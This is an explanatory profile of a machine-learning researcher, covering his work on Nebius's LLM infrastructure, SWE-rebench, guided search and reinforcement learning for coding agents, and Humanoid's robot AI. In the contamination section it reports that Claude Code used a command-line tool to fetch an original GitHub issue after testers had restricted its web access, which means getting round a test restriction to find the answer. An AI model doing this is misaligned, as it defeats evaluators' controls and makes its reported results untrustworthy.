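Many drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that work by attaching to a protein in the body. A protein may change shape when a ligand attaches, so a program that predicts the protein's shape first and then fits the drug to it can get the wrong answer. Charm's software, DragonFold, predicts the shapes of the protein and the ligand together. Built In's *CHARM Therapeutics* calls this "co-folding" and says the software is fast enough to screen large numbers of molecules.

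Yangel's job at Charm is not public. Humanoid lists protein-ligand interactions among the subjects he has worked on. DragonFold addresses the same problem, so he very likely worked on DragonFold or something close to it. He has published nothing on the subject. He can't have stayed much more than two years, because he was at Nebius by June 2024.

### Training models at Nebius

Nebius is what remained of Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of the Russian search business, after it sold everything it owned in Russia in 2024. The deal was worth about $5.4 billion, according to AI Engineer's *Nebius*. Yandex co-founder Volozh runs Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI.

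Yangel led Nebius's LLM research and development team. Nebius explained in *In-house LLM R&D*, an undated post from about 2024, that it wanted its own team to train large models so that it would find the faults in its cloud before customers did. The team was Nebius's first client and was already using the cloud in 2023, so Yangel may have joined that year.

Much of the work was about handling hardware failures. Training a large model keeps many GPUs (the chips that do the calculations) busy for weeks, and some of them will fail. The team's software regularly saved the state of the training in files of up to 3.5 terabytes. It copied the state into ordinary memory first, so that training could continue during the slower copy to storage. Another program restarted stalled jobs and took faulty machines out of use. When training a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural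 network), the team's system did useful calculations at 37% of the chips' theoretical top speed. That was close to what the developers of PyTorch, the standard software for this, had reported.

In 2025 the team published three papers on software engineering agents, which are language models that read, edit and test code over many steps to complete a programming task. Yangel is the last author of all three and, as the team's leader, most likely supervised the work.

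### SWE-rebench: tasks too new to memorise

The usual test for these agents in 2025 was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, hand-checked problems from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. That is enough for testing, but training an agent takes thousands of tasks, and setting up old software projects by hand is slow.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the job. On GitHub, users report a problem as an "issue", and a programmer who fixes it submits a "pull request", a package of proposed changes that often includes new tests. Together these make a ready-made task. The agent gets the issue but not the fix, and the tests check whatever code it writes. The team collected such tasks in four stages:

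1. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 projects written mostly in Python. They kept those that resolved a single issue, changed no more than 15 files, included tests and had made it into the finished project. About 153,400 remained.
2. A language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the projects' installation notes and wrote up to three recipes for installing the software. When a recipe failed, the model read the error messages and corrected it. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
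3. The team installed the software in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs, and ran the tests with and without the human programmer's fix.
4. Another version of the Qwen model, trained on human ratings of SWE-bench tasks, labelled each task for difficulty, for the clarity of the issue and for the correctness of the tests.

The result was 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, about one in seven of the candidates that had passed the initial filter.

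Running the tests before and after a fix shows whether they distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and the pull request that fixes it includes tests for that date and for 1 March. The leap-day test has to fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The 1 March test, which already passed, has to keep passing. If both tests passed on the old code, an agent could get full marks without changing anything.

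The quality labels are less dependable. The labelling model agreed with the human raters 81% of the time on difficulty but only 67% on whether the tests were correct. Its agreement on clarity was 79%, slightly below the roughly 80% it would have reached by giving every issue the more common label. Some of the 21,336 tasks are therefore probably unfair or impossible. The dataset includes the labels, so users can decide how strictly to filter it.

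The other purpose of SWE-rebench was to limit contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench has been public since late 2023, so any model released after that may have memorised some of the fixes. An automatic pipeline can keep supplying issues that are newer than the models, so the models can't have memorised their fixes. The first version of the benchmark had 294 tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues ran every model themselves, with the same prompts and simple tools, because developers who test their own models on SWE-bench often use elaborate setups that make the scores hard to compare.

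They concluded that contamination might have inflated some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. This is hard to confirm, because a model may also do worse on new tasks if those tasks are harder. Even with new tasks, an agent can look up the answer during the test. According to AI Engineer's description of a Nebius conference talk, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used a command-line tool to fetch the original GitHub issue after the testers had restricted its web access.

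### Guided search: choosing when you can't go back

An agent that solves a problem on one attempt may well fail on the next. A long task requires many good decisions in a row. If an agent makes each decision correctly 80% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of getting through ten decisions is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Chess programs search through long chains of decisions by trying a move, seeing where it leads, then undoing it and trying another. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* that a coding agent usually can't undo its actions this way. Its commands change files in the container, but they also start background programs that share memory and send each other messages. Tools for saving and restoring a running container don't reliably preserve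 all of this. Repeating every command in a new container is slow and may not produce the same state, since some results depend on timing or on the clock.

The team therefore used two methods that only move forward. Both need a critic, a second language model that estimates how likely the agent is to eventually succeed if it takes a given action. To train the critic, the team collected 80,000 attempts at real GitHub issues and labeled each attempt 1 if it solved the issue and 0 if it didn't.

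In "1-step lookahead", the agent proposes several actions at each step and carries out only the one that the critic rates highest:

*a*\* = the proposed action *a* with the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is everything that has happened so far and *Q* is the critic's estimate. Suppose the agent could edit a file straight away (*Q* = 0.3), run the failing test first (0.5) or rewrite the whole module (0.1). It runs the test because that has the highest estimate. It never takes the other two actions, so it doesn't have to undo them.

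In "trajectory selection", the agent makes several complete attempts, each in a new container, and the critic picks the most promising one. The critic does this without running the benchmark's hidden tests, so the method can be used in ordinary work, where such tests usually don't exist yet.

The base model was Qwen2.5-72B, which the team had fine-tuned on the model's own successful attempts. The table gives results on 50 tasks picked at random from SWE-bench Verified.

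| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen alone | 22.8% |
| With lookahead | 32.4% |
| With the best of ten attempts | 37.6% |
| With both | 44.1% |

Even the 22.8% relied on restarting the agent whenever it broke down before submitting an answer. Without restarts, it solved 16.2%. On the full benchmark, both methods together reached 40.8% with fifteen attempts per task, a record at the time for models whose weights anyone can download. On the 50 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, went from 22% to 40%. That is only nine more tasks, but it suggests that the gain wasn't specific to Qwen.

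Lookahead adds little compute, since an agent uses most of its compute to reread its long history rather than to write the next command. Running fifteen full attempts, however, takes roughly fifteen times as much compute as running one.

### Reinforcement learning: getting it right the first time

A model that needs only one attempt would use less compute. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) tried to train such a model by rewarding it when its code worked.

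The team began with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Its main problem was that it kept getting the format of its commands wrong. They had it attempt 7,249 tasks from SWE-rebench ten times each and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests (about 9%). They then trained the model to imitate those attempts, leaving out the steps with badly formatted commands, which raised its score to 20.5%.

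Then came the reinforcement learning itself. The model made ten attempts at each task and earned 1 for code that passed the tests and 0 for anything else. It lost points for going on too long. If *n* is the number of steps, *L* the point where the penalty starts and *M* the maximum number of steps, the reward for a long attempt was:

reward = (1 or 0) − (*n* − *L*) / (*M* − *L*)

If *L* were 60 and *M* 80, a success after 70 steps would earn 0.5, and one after 80 steps would earn nothing.

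The software scores each attempt against the other nine. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If two of ten attempts succeed and none runs too long, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each success then scores (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2, and each failure scores −0.5. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. The software drops groups in which all ten attempts earn the same reward, because there is nothing to learn from comparing them.

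Long tasks are hard for this method because it grades dozens of steps with a single score at the end. A failed attempt may contain thirty sensible steps and one bad edit, and the method penalizes all of them equally. It favors the good steps only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the successful ones. Unreliable tests add to the problem by rewarding attempts that pass by luck, so the team ran each task's tests 50 times and threw out any task whose results varied.

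They trained the model in two rounds. In the first, it could take in about 65,000 tokens (pieces of words) of its own history. In the second, they doubled this limit and the maximum number of steps, and removed tasks that had become too easy or that the model had never solved. The table shows the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, including fresh tasks from SWE-rebench.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks, May 2025 | Fresh tasks, June 2025 |
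|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After imitation | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After round one | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After round two | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round and carried over to the fresh tasks, so the model had learned more than how to do well on one benchmark. The second round added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but made no clear difference on the fresh tasks. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 40 fresh tasks per month, too few to detect such a small gain. With one attempt per task, the final model came close to the 40.8% that guided search had reached with fifteen. Given ten attempts, it solved 58.4% of the tasks at least once, so a good critic could probably have improved its results further.

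These scores are now far out of date. In late 2026 the best coding agents regularly complete jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Fresh tasks are still needed, and in March 2026 Nebius released a second version of SWE-rebench that covers more programming languages.

### Robots at Humanoid

The two papers from May 2025 list Yangel's employer as Nebius. The reinforcement learning paper from August lists it as Humanoid, with a note that he did the work at Nebius, so he changed jobs between May and August. Artem Sokolov founded Humanoid in 2024 to build robots for factories and warehouses. The company raised $152 million at a valuation of $1.35 billion in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026). Yangel leads development of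 the robots' AI, from perception to decision-making, and Humanoid's *Meet the team engineering the future* still listed him as Head of AI in June 2026.

No 2026 research paper by him is known, but Humanoid's *KinetIQ*, a technical post from February 2026, describes the AI he is in charge of. The software has four layers. The top layer divides work among a fleet of robots, and the second plans what a single robot should do. The third is a neural network that turns an instruction such as "lift the tote" into movements, and the bottom layer carries them out and keeps the robot steady.

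One technique in the post closely resembles guided search. The neural network also estimates how many steps remain until the task is done, so a robot can consider several short sequences of movements and carry out the one that should finish the task soonest. A robot can't undo a mistake such as dropping a part either. It is unclear whether the idea came from Yangel, because the post has no named authors and other researchers use similar methods.

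Humanoid has also turned to reinforcement learning. In *KinetIQ Ascend* (June 2026), the company argued that a robot that only imitates people can never become faster or more reliable than they are. In its own tests, a few days of training raised a two-armed robot's success rate at lifting containers from 78% to 99%, according to The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026). The target is 99.9%, because a robot on a production line repeats its task thousands of times a day, and at 99% it would still fail ten times in every thousand.

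### Public statements about the future of AI

Yangel's only known comment on where AI is heading comes from Humanoid's 2025 announcement of his appointment. He said that AI had spent the last decade mostly in the digital world and that "the next frontier is physical", by which he meant robots that can perceive, reason and act. He didn't say how soon he expected this or why, and a robotics company's press release about a new hire is unlikely to include any doubts he has about robots. No public statement by him about AI safety, or about when AI might match people at all kinds of tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), has turned up in Russian or English.
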